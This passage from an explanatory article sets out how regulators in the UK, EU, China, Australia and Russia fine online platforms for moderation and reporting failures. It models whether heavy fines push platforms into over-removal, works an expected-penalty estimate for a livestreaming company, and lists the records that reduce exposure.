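Failing to answer a regulator is a separate breach. Ofcom fined AVS, Kick Online and 8579 for it separately, and added small daily penalties of £200 for Kick Online and £250 for 8579 until they listed all their adult sites. *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan* (Wilkins, 2026) gives three daily penalties of £500, £200 and £100, which would total £48,000 if all three ran for 60 days. Australia's online safety regulator fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to answer questions about how it handled child abuse material.

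Fines can be much larger for a big company. The EU can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which would be €100 million for the firm in the first table. In China, a platform that fails to keep records of illegal content or report it to the authorities breaks the same article as one that fails to remove it.

### Do heavy fines cause over-removal?

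The main objection to heavy fines is that platforms will protect themselves by removing lawful content. The threshold formula from earlier shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a Chinese platform expects to pay 7,000 yuan for each obscene stream it misses (Kuaishou's fine divided by the estimated number of accounts) and loses 50 yuan for each innocent stream it ends. If it considers only money, it will end any stream with more than a 50/7,050, or 0.7%, chance of being obscene. More than 99% of the streams it ended near that threshold would be innocent.

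One reply is that fines for bad systems give platforms no reason to end doubtful streams. If the regulator fines a platform for having no night staff or no emergency plan, ending one more doubtful stream does nothing to reduce the fine. This is a good argument for the British and EU approach, but only if regulators keep to it. A platform that expects an investigation after every notorious stream will still be afraid of missing one.

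A second reply is to penalise wrongful removals too. Let *F* be the expected fine for missing a violation and *G* the expected fine for wrongly removing an innocent item. With *W* and *H* as before, the threshold becomes

Threshold = (W + G) / (W + G + H + F)

Fines leave the threshold unchanged if *G*/*F* = *W*/*H*. In the earlier street-fight example, where *W* was 9 and *H* was 1, a fine of 9 for a missed detection lowered the threshold for removal from 90% to 47%. Restoring it to 90% would take a fine of 81 for each wrongful removal, nine times as much. No regulator penalizes wrongful removal nearly that heavily. The EU has some penalties for how platforms restrict content, because failing to explain a restriction or handle a complaint properly also breaches the Digital Services Act and falls under the same 6% limit. The Chinese and Malaysian rules in the table have no equivalent penalties.

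Real fines are also far smaller than the legal maximum, which weakens the objection. A large company has little reason to wreck its service to avoid a fine worth seven hours' revenue. But smaller platforms may not be able to dismiss a fine so easily, and neither can an employee who faces one personally. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* puts the new limit for directly responsible individuals at 1 million yuan. A manager facing that fine will probably remove more content than is in the company's interest.

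#### Fines as censorship

The other objection is that governments can use fines to suppress speech they dislike. РИА Новости's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал Twitch на 14 миллионов рублей* (2026) reports that a Moscow court imposed two fines totalling 14 million roubles on Twitch on 7 October 2026 for not deleting banned information. The offence covers calls to extremism, sexual images of minors and information about making or using drugs, but the report does not specify which of these Twitch left up. This matters because removing child abuse images is a duty almost everywhere, while Russia has applied the label "extremist" to Meta and to what it calls the international LGBT movement.

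The censorship stems largely from Russia's definition of illegal content rather than from fines themselves, but fines still do harm because they help Russia enforce that definition against foreign companies that might otherwise ignore it. Requiring a court to approve the fine is not enough protection, since a court imposed this one. Publishing the specific content at issue would help more, because outsiders could then judge whether the state was punishing abuse or dissent. Neither the Twitch report nor the Huya notice identifies that content.

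### A worked estimate

A platform can turn these cases into a rough estimate with one formula:

Expected penalty per year = chance of a serious failure × chance that it leads to a fine × average fine

Suppose a livestreaming company with €10 billion in revenue operates in several countries and has a serious detection failure, meaning a flood of offensive streams like the one in December 2025. The cases suggest three different penalty amounts.

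The lowest estimate uses Kuaishou's fine as a share of its revenue, 0.083%, which gives €8.3 million. The middle estimate is based on Ofcom's fines for missing age checks in the table, which were between 2.5% and 7.5% of £18 million, the maximum for a small company. For a large company the maximum is 10% of revenue, and 5% of that is €50 million. This is a guess, because Ofcom has yet to fine a very large company and may not apply the same proportion to one. The highest estimate is the full EU maximum, €600 million.

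The chances in the next table are invented. The first set is for a company that responds slowly and keeps poor records, and the second is for a company that responds quickly and can prove it.

| | Slow, poor records | Fast, good records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fine is €8.3 million | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a fine is €50 million | 38% | 19.5% |
| Chance that a fine is €600 million | 2% | 0.5% |
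| Average fine | €36 million | €19.4 million |
| Chance of a serious failure in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the failure leads to a fine | 50% | 30% |
| **Expected penalty per year** | **€1.8 million** | **€0.6 million** |

A third of the first company's average fine comes from the 2% chance of the maximum. If that chance were 4%, with the middle amount correspondingly less likely, the average would rise from €36 million to €47 million. Nobody can tell 2% from 4% on the evidence so far, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low.

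Suspension adds to the cost. If livestreaming brings in 27% of revenue, as at Kuaishou, each day of suspension costs €7.4 million. A 20% chance of a one-week suspension after a serious failure would add about €1 million a year.

Even so, the expected penalty is small beside the company's revenue. At €30,000 per moderator, €1.8 million would pay for 60 people, or about 14 on duty at any time. A company that based its safety spending on fines alone would probably spend too little, because most of the harm falls on viewers and is not in the formula.

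#### Records that reduce the estimate

Good records cannot prevent an attack, but they can make a fine less likely or smaller. The most useful are these:

- A timeline of the incident with the first flag, the alarm, each decision and the name of the person who made it. It lets the company show that it kept new streams out of recommended feeds after 12 minutes, if it did.
- Counts of accounts, streams and viewer-minutes from the company's own servers. Without them, the public figure will be an outsider's estimate, as with the 17,000 accounts at Kuaishou.
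- Risk assessments, staff rosters and the results of emergency drills, all dated before the incident. They are the best evidence against a finding of negligence, which an EU fine requires unless the breach was intentional. They are also cheap compared with the £50,000 fine that Ofcom imposed on 4chan for lacking an adequate risk assessment.
- The offending footage and its logs, for at least the 60 days that Chinese livestreaming rules require.
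- Reports to the police and regulators, with the times the company sent them.
- Regular samples of the moderation system's errors, including streams it wrongly ended. These show a regulator how much lawful speech a stricter threshold would cost.
- A list of every question from a regulator, with its deadline and the person responsible for the answer.

Accurate records can also prove the regulator's case. If a log shows that managers saw an alarm at 10:10 and did nothing until midnight, the company will find it hard to dispute the delay. Keeping vaguer logs or giving an incomplete answer to hide such a delay would be unwise in the EU, where this company could be fined up to €100 million for misleading the Commission. That is nearly three times the average fine estimated for the failure itself.
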